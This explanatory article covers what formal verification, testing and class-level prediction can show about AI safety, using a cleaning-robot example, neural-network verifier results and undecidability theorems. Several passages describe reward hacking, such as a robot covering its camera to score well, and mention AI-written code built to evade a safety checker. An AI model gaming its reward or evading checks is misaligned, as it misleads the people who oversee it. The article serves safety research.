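# What formal methods and testing can and cannot show about AI safety, and the case for predicting future classes of systems

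## What do formal methods, testing and the prediction of future systems each claim to do?

AI safety engineers try to find out, before an AI system does harm, whether it will stay within acceptable limits. They mostly do this by proving mathematically that a model of the system meets a written requirement (formal verification), or by running the system and judging what it does (testing). A smaller line of research uses the mathematical form shared by a family of systems to derive how every member would behave, including members that nobody has built. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard argued that AI safety also needs this kind of prediction, because proofs and tests concern only systems that already exist. This section uses an office-cleaning robot to introduce the terms needed to follow their argument.

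### The robot, its reward and its specification

A system is whatever the engineers have chosen to judge. It could be a robot's software alone, the software with its motors and camera, or all of that plus the building and the people in it. The choice matters because a claim about the software may have little bearing on the building. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines an autonomous system as one that decides for itself what to do and when. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) adds that such systems pursue goals in complex and unpredictable environments with only limited human intervention. Computer scientists also use the broader word "agent", which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes as an entity that perceives and acts.

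*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional cleaning robot to illustrate how AI systems can cause accidents. Suppose the robot has a dirt sensor, consisting of a camera and a small program that scores what the camera sees from 0 (filthy) to 10 (spotless), and that this score is the robot's reward.

Reinforcement learning is the method of training an agent by reward. At each step the robot receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a number and a new observation. Nobody tells it which action was right. Early on it acts more or less at random, and the training procedure then adjusts it so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Some actions pay off only later (fetching the vacuum cleaner removes no dirt), so the quantity to maximise is a sum over time, usually written

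r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, delaying a score of 10 by ten steps cuts its weight in the sum to about 3.5. The method is no curiosity of robotics. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes its modern form, which uses neural networks, as one of the central frameworks of AI and covers its use in training language models.

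The people in the office want clean floors, and the sensor's score is only a proxy for that. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows how easily a proxy can go wrong with the example of a house whose owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. A reward that counted clean rooms would rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the owner values them at 2.5 against 3. In this setting, a reward can be hacked exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from their true value. The office robot could also use cruder methods. Amodei and colleagues point out that if its reward depends on finding no mess, it might disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque.

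A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, "the robot never brings a wet mop within ten centimetres of a power socket" is a specification, but "keep the office clean" is too vague to be one. Specifications can also include times and probabilities. *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, gives the example of a robot that must have at least an 80% probability of replying to a question within 30 seconds. People use both rewards and specifications to try to write down what they want, but the training procedure pushes the robot towards more reward, while engineers check whether the robot meets the specification.

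### A test, a proof and a result about a class

Suppose the engineers run the robot for a week in each of forty offices, and the wet mop never comes near a socket. They have learned how the robot behaved in those offices during those weeks. To predict how it will behave in another office, they have to assume that the new office resembles the others in whatever ways affect the mop. This assumption is common and often a good one.

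Testing fails under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the shift from training, in which people deploy a system in circumstances unlike those it learned in. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to clean in an office, whose strategies might be dangerous on a factory floor. They worry especially about silent errors, where the machine carries on as usual and nothing signals that its circumstances are unfamiliar.

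A proof works on a description of the robot instead. Model checking, the most common kind of formal verification according to Fisher and colleagues, exhaustively checks all the behaviours of a system against a logical specification. For the mop, the engineers might divide the office into twenty squares and record which square the robot occupies, whether the mop is wet, and whether the battery is low. That makes 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 possible states. They also write down which actions lead from one state to another. A program then starts from the initial state and follows every permitted action until there are no new states to reach. If one of the states it finds has a wet mop beside a socket, the program returns the sequence of actions that led there as a counterexample. If none does, the specification holds for all of the model's infinitely many runs, however long.

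The forty weeks of testing could never have covered all those runs. But the theorem covers only the model's eighty states and the transitions between them. If real mops drip and the model leaves that out, the socket can get wet even though the theorem is true. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) adds that the specification may omit something people care about and that the proof itself may contain a mistake.

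Fisher and colleagues accept that no model of the real world is exact, and they choose their claims accordingly. In one example, a robot searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. This proof covers only the robot's choices given its beliefs. Its sensors may still miss a survivor under rubble, so other methods have to check whether its beliefs are accurate.

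A class of agents is the set of all agents that satisfy some stated assumptions, whether or not anyone has built them. One example is the class of agents that choose whichever course of action gives the highest expected total of a sensor's readings. Suppose such an agent cleans, its sensor is a camera it can reach, and it knows that hanging a clean white cloth over the lens would give a steady score of 10 per step. Cleaning scores 9 per step on average, because people keep dropping crumbs. Fetching and hanging the cloth takes five steps, during which the agent scores nothing. Without discounting, the total over T steps is 9T for cleaning and 10(T − 5) for covering the camera, so covering the camera gives the higher total when T is greater than 50. If cleaning averages 9.9 per step, the break-even point rises to 500 steps, and there is always a break-even point unless cleaning is perfect.

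That arithmetic applies to any robot that meets the assumptions, whether it is on sale today or will be designed in twenty years, and regardless of whether it has wheels, what make of camera it uses or how its software works. Whether a given robot meets the assumptions has to be checked separately. For example, a robot that never touched its lens during training may have no tendency to cover it, even though reinforcement learning shaped everything it does.

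| Approach | What it is about | How far the conclusion reaches | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | This robot, in the rooms the engineers tried | What it did there | To go further: new rooms resemble the ones tried |
| Formal verification | A model of this robot and a written specification | Every behaviour the model allows | The model matches the robot and its surroundings, and the specification captures what people care about |
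| Class result | All agents that maximise a sensor's reading under stated conditions | Every member of the class, built or not | The agent in question belongs to the class |

### The argument of 2014

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) is an opinion piece of a few pages that *Communications of the ACM* published that September. Muehlhauser was then the director of MIRI, and Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their argument follows, with its steps in order and the links between them made explicit.

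1. AI systems will become increasingly independent of people, who will be no more able to monitor their decisions than they are now able to check all the arithmetic that computers do.
2. Safety engineering for AI consists mostly of a combination of formal methods and testing.
3. Engineers can apply these methods only to particular systems that already exist.
4. Future AI systems will need to explore and learn models of the world, which sets them apart from the systems of 2014.
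5. So there is a need for a further approach, complementary to the other two, which predicts the properties and behaviour of broad classes of future agents from their mathematical structure.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard support the first step with a case from finance, which they use to argue that AI systems can do a lot of damage even if they are only ever tools of human masters. On 1 August 2012, the automated trading programs of Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in US equities, lost the firm $440 million before tax, and it had to raise $400 million quickly to avoid bankruptcy. The programs were tools in this sense, but they made millions of decisions a day and had enough authority over money to nearly ruin their owner.

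Muehlhauser and Hibbard make a narrow objection in the second and third steps. They call formal methods and testing powerful, but say these methods "lack foresight". Before a robot exists, engineers can't test it in forty offices, and without a particular design they can't write down its eighty states. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also say that existing techniques for verifying autonomous agents apply only to particular systems and to avoiding unwanted optima in specific utility functions (rules that give each outcome a number according to how desirable it is). They cite a review by Fisher and colleagues, who list the ability to plan and to learn among the aspects of autonomy they had not yet considered in any detail.

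The fourth step is learning a model of the world, and systems differ in how much of the model they learn. One cleaning robot might start with a floor plan that its makers drew. Another might start with the same plan and measure how slippery each square is, which means it learns the parameters of a model that somebody else defined. Muehlhauser and Hibbard place the systems of their day in these two groups. A third robot might start with no plan and work out from experience what produces its sensor readings. It could learn to represent things that no engineer put on a plan, including the connection between a cloth on the lens and a score of 10. An engineer who wants to verify this robot therefore cannot simply write out its model of the office beforehand.

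The conclusion is named after exploratory engineering, the study of devices that known science permits but nobody can yet make. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about an unknown world and maximises reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard allow that such models might never lead to useful designs, but expect them to give early notice of problems and indicate which research is worth doing. They cite a 2011 analysis by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which several kinds of advanced agent maximise their reward by taking direct control of their own inputs, as the robot does with its cloth, while some other kinds resist doing so.

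Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe the goal as determining whether learning agents will keep within prespecified constraints "after learning". They took the sentence from Diana Spears, who worked on formal verification. In an interview with MIRI, she explained that she studied agents whose plans consist of a finite set of states and transitions, much like the eighty-state model above. She asked what happens when learning alters part of a plan, for example by changing the destination in "move from location 3 to location 4" to location 6. For some kinds of learning step and some kinds of safety property, she proved that a property which held before learning must still hold afterwards, so it doesn't need to be checked again. For others she had no such guarantee, and she developed methods that re-verify only the altered part of the plan and whatever depends on it. In her experiments, this was up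 to half a billion times faster than verifying the whole plan again, on plans she described as tiny by real-world standards.

Proof and prediction are less sharply separated than the numbered steps make them appear. Spears's guarantees also cover a class, which consists of every plan that a permitted learning step can produce from a safe one. But they require that somebody has already verified the starting plan, and that we know exactly which learning step took place. Muehlhauser and Hibbard want looser conclusions about a much wider class, such as what follows if we know only that an agent seeks to maximise reward from its environment.

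The article calls this work "complementary" to the older methods and does not propose giving up proofs or tests. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a companion piece from MIRI, distinguishes research on tools for checking that complex systems match their specifications from research that builds simple mathematical models of agents to learn what the specifications should require. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that could adapt to a very wide range of situations and still achieve its goals.) The piece argues that each kind of research needs the other, because clear models of agents make it easier to design systems that engineers can verify, and verification will not establish safety if people have a poor understanding of what kind of system they want. In the office example, the calculation about the cloth would give the engineers a reason to add "nothing may cover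 the lens" to the specification. They would still have to prove that the robot's software meets this requirement, and then test the robot in real rooms.

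## What can formal verification prove about an AI system that exists?

The model of the office robot had eighty states, so a program could check every one. That isn't possible for a neural network that takes images as input. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are far more possible images than any computer could try. A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs about a network, therefore has to handle whole regions of inputs at once.

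*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the verification problem in its usual form. The engineers supply a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier tries to show that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. For the robot's camera, the inputs might be all images that differ from one photograph of a power socket by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value, and the unsafe outputs might be every label except "socket". A proof would show that no change that small to the photograph can alter its label, a property called local robustness.

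### Bounds and cases

A neural network consists of units. Each unit adds up the values it receives, multiplied by weights that training has set, and passes the sum through a simple function. A very common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
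y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the engineers need to know that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method calculates an interval for each value in the network, working from the inputs to the output. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y never exceeds 1. It is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, when both depend on the same difference and one is zero whenever the other is positive.

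Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ fixes this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which can't exceed 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which can't exceed 1 either. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 for all inputs. Splitting helps because the network is linear within each case, and linear functions are easy to bound.

A unit is undecided if the bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative. Splitting on n undecided units may produce 2ⁿ cases, which is over a billion for n = 30. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because one split can decide several units, as it did here, and a verifier can drop any case in which the bounds already prove the property. Computer scientists call this procedure branch and bound.

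Better bounds also reduce the number of splits needed. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. That gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The x's cancel when these are added, so y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Some verifiers get a similar effect from zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as sets of points reached from a centre by moving any amount from −1 to 1 along each of several directions. Two quantities that share a direction move together, so the verifier keeps track of how they are related. But the line gives ½ at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Such errors build up over many layers, so large networks tend to need both good bounds and splitting.

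A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they can't give a bound tighter than y ≤ 2 in the example. Adding case splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, though it may take too long to be practical.

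### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. Its program builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the program treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function, and corrects them as it runs. To guarantee that it finishes, it may have to consider the active and inactive cases of some ReLUs separately, but often this isn't necessary.

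Verification researchers still use a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the set-up. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Five inputs give the state of the aircraft, five outputs score the possible turns, and the system recommends the turn with the lowest score. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more to a single network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, three verifiers settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

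Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network on that input. Deciding whether a violation exists is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a method that solves all of those problems quickly. A benchmark by Edoardo Manino shows where the difficulty comes from. He turned 100 logical formulas, with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, into networks with one hidden layer. Each network has an input that violates the property exactly when some combination of yeses and noes makes its formula true, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such formula. NP-completeness is a result about worst cases, though, and four of the verifiers in the 2026 competition settled all 100 of Manino's networks.

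### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers from different research groups on the same problems, on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 cases on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 cases, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

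| Benchmark | Parameters in the largest network | Property | Time limit per case | Cases the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules for turn advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generators | 68 million | The car in the generated image is at the requested distance | 17 minutes on average | 20 of 21 |
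| Small-photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels do not alter the label | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The 94% measures success on the competition's benchmarks, so it doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed on networks in general. The entrants vote on which benchmarks count in the main track, and the people who propose a benchmark choose its time limits. The tiny sentence filters supply almost a third of the cases, and without them the winner's share is 91%. The totals also can't be used to measure a trend, because the problems change from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks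 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported 16 benchmarks in the main track, and there were 24 a year later.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but only five inputs, so their input can vary in few directions. The VGGNet-16 cases range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have under 80,000 parameters, yet the winner left more than a third of their cases unsettled.

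A network's training also affects how much anyone can prove about it. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to certify. One of them labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0%, meaning that the label is right and provably stays right when every colour value shifts by up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand shifts of 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Making a network certifiably robust therefore lowers its ordinary accuracy. Certification is also slow, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks on the six networks were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

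A verifier can give wrong answers even when its method is sound, because the program that implements the method can have bugs or rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and looks for the extremes, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound, and the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers on the image generators. But the runner-up had no penalties in the main track, even though its developers had used Claude to write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of having verifiers output their proofs. A simpler program could then check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the verifier.

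### Transformers and language models

Modern language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the input influences each other part. Attention multiplies computed values together and uses exponentials, so splitting a unit into two cases no longer makes the computation linear. The competition's vision transformers were therefore small, with two or three layers and one standard component replaced by a simpler one. Their accuracy was about 60%.

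One verifier, ACT, returned a proof for all 200 transformer cases, while the winner proved 123. This isn't enough to conclude that the problem is solved. The people who built the benchmark removed most of the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. If nearly all the remaining cases have no known violation, a program that always answered "proved" would score very well.

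Researchers have so far produced certificates for parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a variant of zonotopes to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. It gives guaranteed bounds on attention in the first layer, taking about one second per sample, and extends the method to the second layer. The second-layer test covered 480 combinations of sample, attention unit and text position, drawn from only five samples. Such results help researchers check whether their explanation of a model's inner workings still holds when the input varies slightly, but they don't constrain what the whole model will write.

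Text also makes it harder to choose the set of inputs, because the words in a sentence can't be changed by tiny amounts as the pixels in an image can. One alternative is to ask about all texts up to a certain length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try a number of texts proportional to that total. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of texts with a structure that a program can exploit, such as all the texts that follow a given grammar.

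The sentence filters in VNN-COMP use another workaround. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in various ways, drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists, and asked whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the same, correct class. One of their two datasets consists of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 contained a counterexample.

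### Randomised smoothing

If a probabilistic guarantee is enough, there is no need to look inside the network. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common label. Suppose the network labels 940 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". We can then be more than 99.9% confident that it would label at least 90% of all possible noisy copies "cat". A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a majority that large.

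If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label's share of the vote is at least p, the winning label provably cannot change for any image within a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is measured as straight-line distance over all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In a 32-by-32 colour image, a change of that size spread evenly would move every value by about 3/255.

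The method only needs to run the network, so it works for any architecture and for much larger networks than branch and bound can handle. However, the certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. Every answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs, the noise reduces accuracy somewhat, and there is a small chance that a misleading sample produced a false certificate. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes a similar trade-off for verification in general: formal proofs give firm guarantees but scale badly, while statistical methods suit uncertain models better but give only probabilistic guarantees.

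### Verified software around the model

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about the ordinary software that surrounds it. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel prevents a program from altering data unless the program holds a token that gives it the right to do so. The proofs apply only if the processor works as documented.

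Suppose the office robot runs on seL4. Its navigation network sits in one compartment, and a short program that limits the motor speed sits in another. If the navigation compartment holds no token for the limiter's memory, nothing the network computes can switch the limiter off. It makes no difference whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion, whether anybody understands it, or whether it has been retrained since the proof. (A shield, a verified component that blocks forbidden actions, needs this sort of protection if the system it restrains is not to tamper with it.)

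The same approach could keep a language model from reading the files that store its own weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth among the ten most important areas, and their example is a provable mechanism to stop data or models from leaving a system without permission. But access rules only determine who may use what. If an AI agent has permission to send email, a kernel that enforces those rules perfectly will still let it send a fraudulent message.

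### How far the proofs reach

The most common of these guarantees for image classifiers is local robustness, which is proved only for specific images, so a proof for 200 photographs does not cover a 201st. The permitted changes to each image are also often tiny. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers small movements of a robot's camera, which are a realistic concern, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticises robustness research for often limiting attacks on vision systems to pixel changes of bounded size, when the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

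Bounds on a network's output can also be used to prove properties of the system it controls. In one group of control tasks in the competition, the verifier had to consider every state in a bounded region and show both that a safety condition holds there and that the system will never leave the safe set. The winner settled all 12 cases. The networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and the systems they control have between two and six state variables.

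No case in the competition used a network larger than VGGNet-16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their current models, but Kimi K2, a language model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about one trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. The proofs about VGGNet-16 concern how changing an image's pixels affects the label the network gives it, in 18 chosen cases.

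## What stops a proof from covering the safety of a whole AI system?

Even if a verifier could check all of the office robot's software, neural networks included, in a second, the engineers still could not prove that the robot is safe. They would need a precise definition of "safe", which nobody can yet write. They would also need to give the verifier a description of the office, and the proof would hold only for that description. Theorems about what no verifier can do at any speed concern a separate limit, though people sometimes cite them as if they settled these two problems.

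### Specifying harm

The rule about the wet mop and the socket works as a specification because a program can calculate a distance, but no such calculation tells it whether "the robot harms nobody" is true. An engineer might start by limiting how hard the robot may push against a person. That limit doesn't cover a wet floor that somebody slips on, a cable the robot drags across a doorway, an earring it vacuums up or the conversations its microphone records. She can write a clause for each of these, but she can't show that the list is complete. The verifier can't either, because it checks only the clauses it receives.

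Some harms are hard to express in even one clause of a specification. A genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, so a chatbot that obeyed a rule against false statements could still spread misinformation. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe a program that damages Bob but spares Alice, who may therefore consider it safe. Alice and Bob might also agree that another program is safe because neither notices that it harms Eve. Franco and Gershenson assume that one program is dangerous, without defining danger, and count any program that computes the same thing as dangerous too.

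Putting a number on one particular harm is more practical. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, suggests specifications that limit how much a system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Suppose that on any given day 1 office worker in 10,000 slips if nobody mops, and 1.5 in 10,000 slip if the robot does. The robot adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the daily risk, so it meets a rule that allows it to add at most 1 in 10,000. The rule is precise, but somebody had to choose falls as the harm to count and 1 in 10,000 as the limit. The plan includes research on how the people affected could agree on such choices. Calculating the figure of 1.5 also requires a model of how people walk on wet floors, in addition to the robot's software.

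AI systems that are good at finding proofs will make the specification matter more. A simple program can check their proofs. Ammann expects that, as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. If an AI also drafts the specification, it could draft one that is easy to meet, and the checker would still accept the proof.

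### Describing the world

An inexact model can still be useful if it includes whatever really happens. When the robot brakes at speed v on a floor with friction coefficient μ, it slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it slides 0.10 metres on a dry floor with μ = 0.5 and 0.51 metres on a slippery one with μ = 0.1. Even if the engineers don't know how slippery the floor will be, they can prove that the robot stops within 0.6 metres for every μ from 0.1 upwards. But if somebody spills cooking oil and μ drops to 0.05, the robot slides 1.02 metres. The proof doesn't cover this case because the engineers didn't think to include values of μ below 0.1.

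Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They wanted to make sure that bugs in the software wouldn't cause it to fail. Their result did not cover a short circuit in the computer running the software, or the descent through the atmosphere. To prove that the rover would land safely, they would have needed a model that was certain to cover the actual descent.

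For some systems, nobody knows the rules needed to build such a model. The mechanics of a braking robot are well understood, but the effects of a new virus on a human body are not. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, a minimal cell chosen to make the job manageable. A human body has tens of trillions of larger cells. Even with the right rules, simulating a particular person's body would require detailed measurements of it as a starting point.

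Anyone who relies on a proof also assumes that it describes the system they are using. Ammann notes that people who didn't produce the proof need good reason to believe this. A robot's owner could at least compare the robot's software with the software in the proof, but someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see what software is running.

### What no verifier can decide

The computational limits would remain even with a perfect specification and a perfect model. They go back to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Running the program will show that it stops if it does, but while it is still running, you may not know whether to keep waiting. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve this problem correctly in every case. If a program H could, somebody could write a program D that reads the text of any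 program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it doesn't". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D and can't be correct in every case.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose that, for any given function, a set C contains either all the programs that compute it or none of them. Then no program can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to C, unless C is empty or contains all programs. The theorem applies to "never outputs the command to drive the wet mop into a socket" but not to "has fewer than 1,000 lines", since a long program and a short one can compute the same function.

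The proof turns a method for deciding C into a method for deciding the halting problem, which Turing had ruled out. Consider the silent program, which runs forever and outputs nothing. Assume that it is outside C. (If it is inside, apply the argument to the programs outside C, because a method that decides one set also decides the other.) Pick any program q in C. Now take any program m and any input w, and write a new program r that does the following:

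1. It runs m on w and keeps the results to itself.
2. If m ever stops, r goes on to behave exactly like q.

If m stops on w, then r computes the same function as q, so r is in C. If m never stops on w, then r never outputs anything, so it computes the same function as the silent program and is outside C. Deciding whether r is in C would therefore also decide whether m stops on w. The construction works for every m and w, so a method for deciding C would solve the halting problem.

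For the robot, r might be a program that carries out a long calculation and then drives the wet mop into a socket. It is safe exactly when the calculation never ends. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example where nobody knows whether the calculation ends. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have failed to settle that conjecture since 1742. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test that people have time to run.

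Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that contains no motor commands can't move a mop. A checker that approves exactly the programs without motor commands always finishes, never approves a dangerous program, and approves infinitely many programs. It is too strict for a cleaning robot because it rejects every program that moves the robot safely. Better checkers also reject some safe programs in order to never approve a dangerous one.

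Engineers can also restrict the design. The theorem doesn't apply to the robot with eighty states, because a program can visit all of them. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps, so verifying it is a finite problem, though it often takes a great deal of computation. A shield only checks each command as it arrives, which doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

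Franco and Gershenson point out that a language model does a bounded amount of work to compute its next piece of text, but the same model with an external memory can carry out any computation. For an AI agent that can also write and run programs, predicting whether it will ever run a dangerous one is in general as hard as the halting problem.

Real agents have time limits, which makes the question decidable, because running a program for T steps shows whether it misbehaves in those steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives before time runs out is wrong. Limiting a program's memory also makes the question decidable, but a program with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰,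 possible states.

### Impossibility results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers apply arguments like these to AI safety. What they show depends on what they mean by "safe".

In Pérez-Acle's main setting, a program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation. A gatekeeper uses a rulebook to approve programs, and each approval must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that a rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. One such program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rulebook approved this program, the program would find the evidence and perform the operation, so the approval would be wrong. A rulebook that never approves unsafe programs therefore can't approve this one, so the program never finds the evidence and is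 safe.

But anyone who trusts the rulebook has just followed a proof that this program is safe, and could add the program to the rulebook. The longer rulebook would then fail to cover some other safe program. Every rulebook leaves out some safe program, but the theorem doesn't produce one that can't be proved safe under any rulebook. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. That is reassuring about ordinary code, but less so about code from an AI system trying to get past the checker.

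His definition is close to what engineers mean by a safety property, though much narrower than what most people mean by safety. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is further from ordinary use. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know"; trusted if people assume that it is safe; and an AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

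In the simplest case, the system A always gives an answer, and its task is to determine whether programs always stop. We can write a program G that runs A on G itself. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever; otherwise G stops. A safe system can't answer that G always stops, because that answer would be false. So G does stop, and people who trust A can prove this by the same reasoning, which means they can solve a problem that A can't.

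By this definition, a system would be safe if it correctly told a burglar which houses were empty, or if it answered "don't know" to everything. The definition of AGI is also unusually strict, since missing one problem disqualifies a system. The people in the proof also rely on the premise that A is safe, which A could not act on in this case without becoming unsafe. Panigrahy and Sharan say that real deployments could rely on more practical definitions. The theorem gives no reason to think that a truthful system would be weak at ordinary work.

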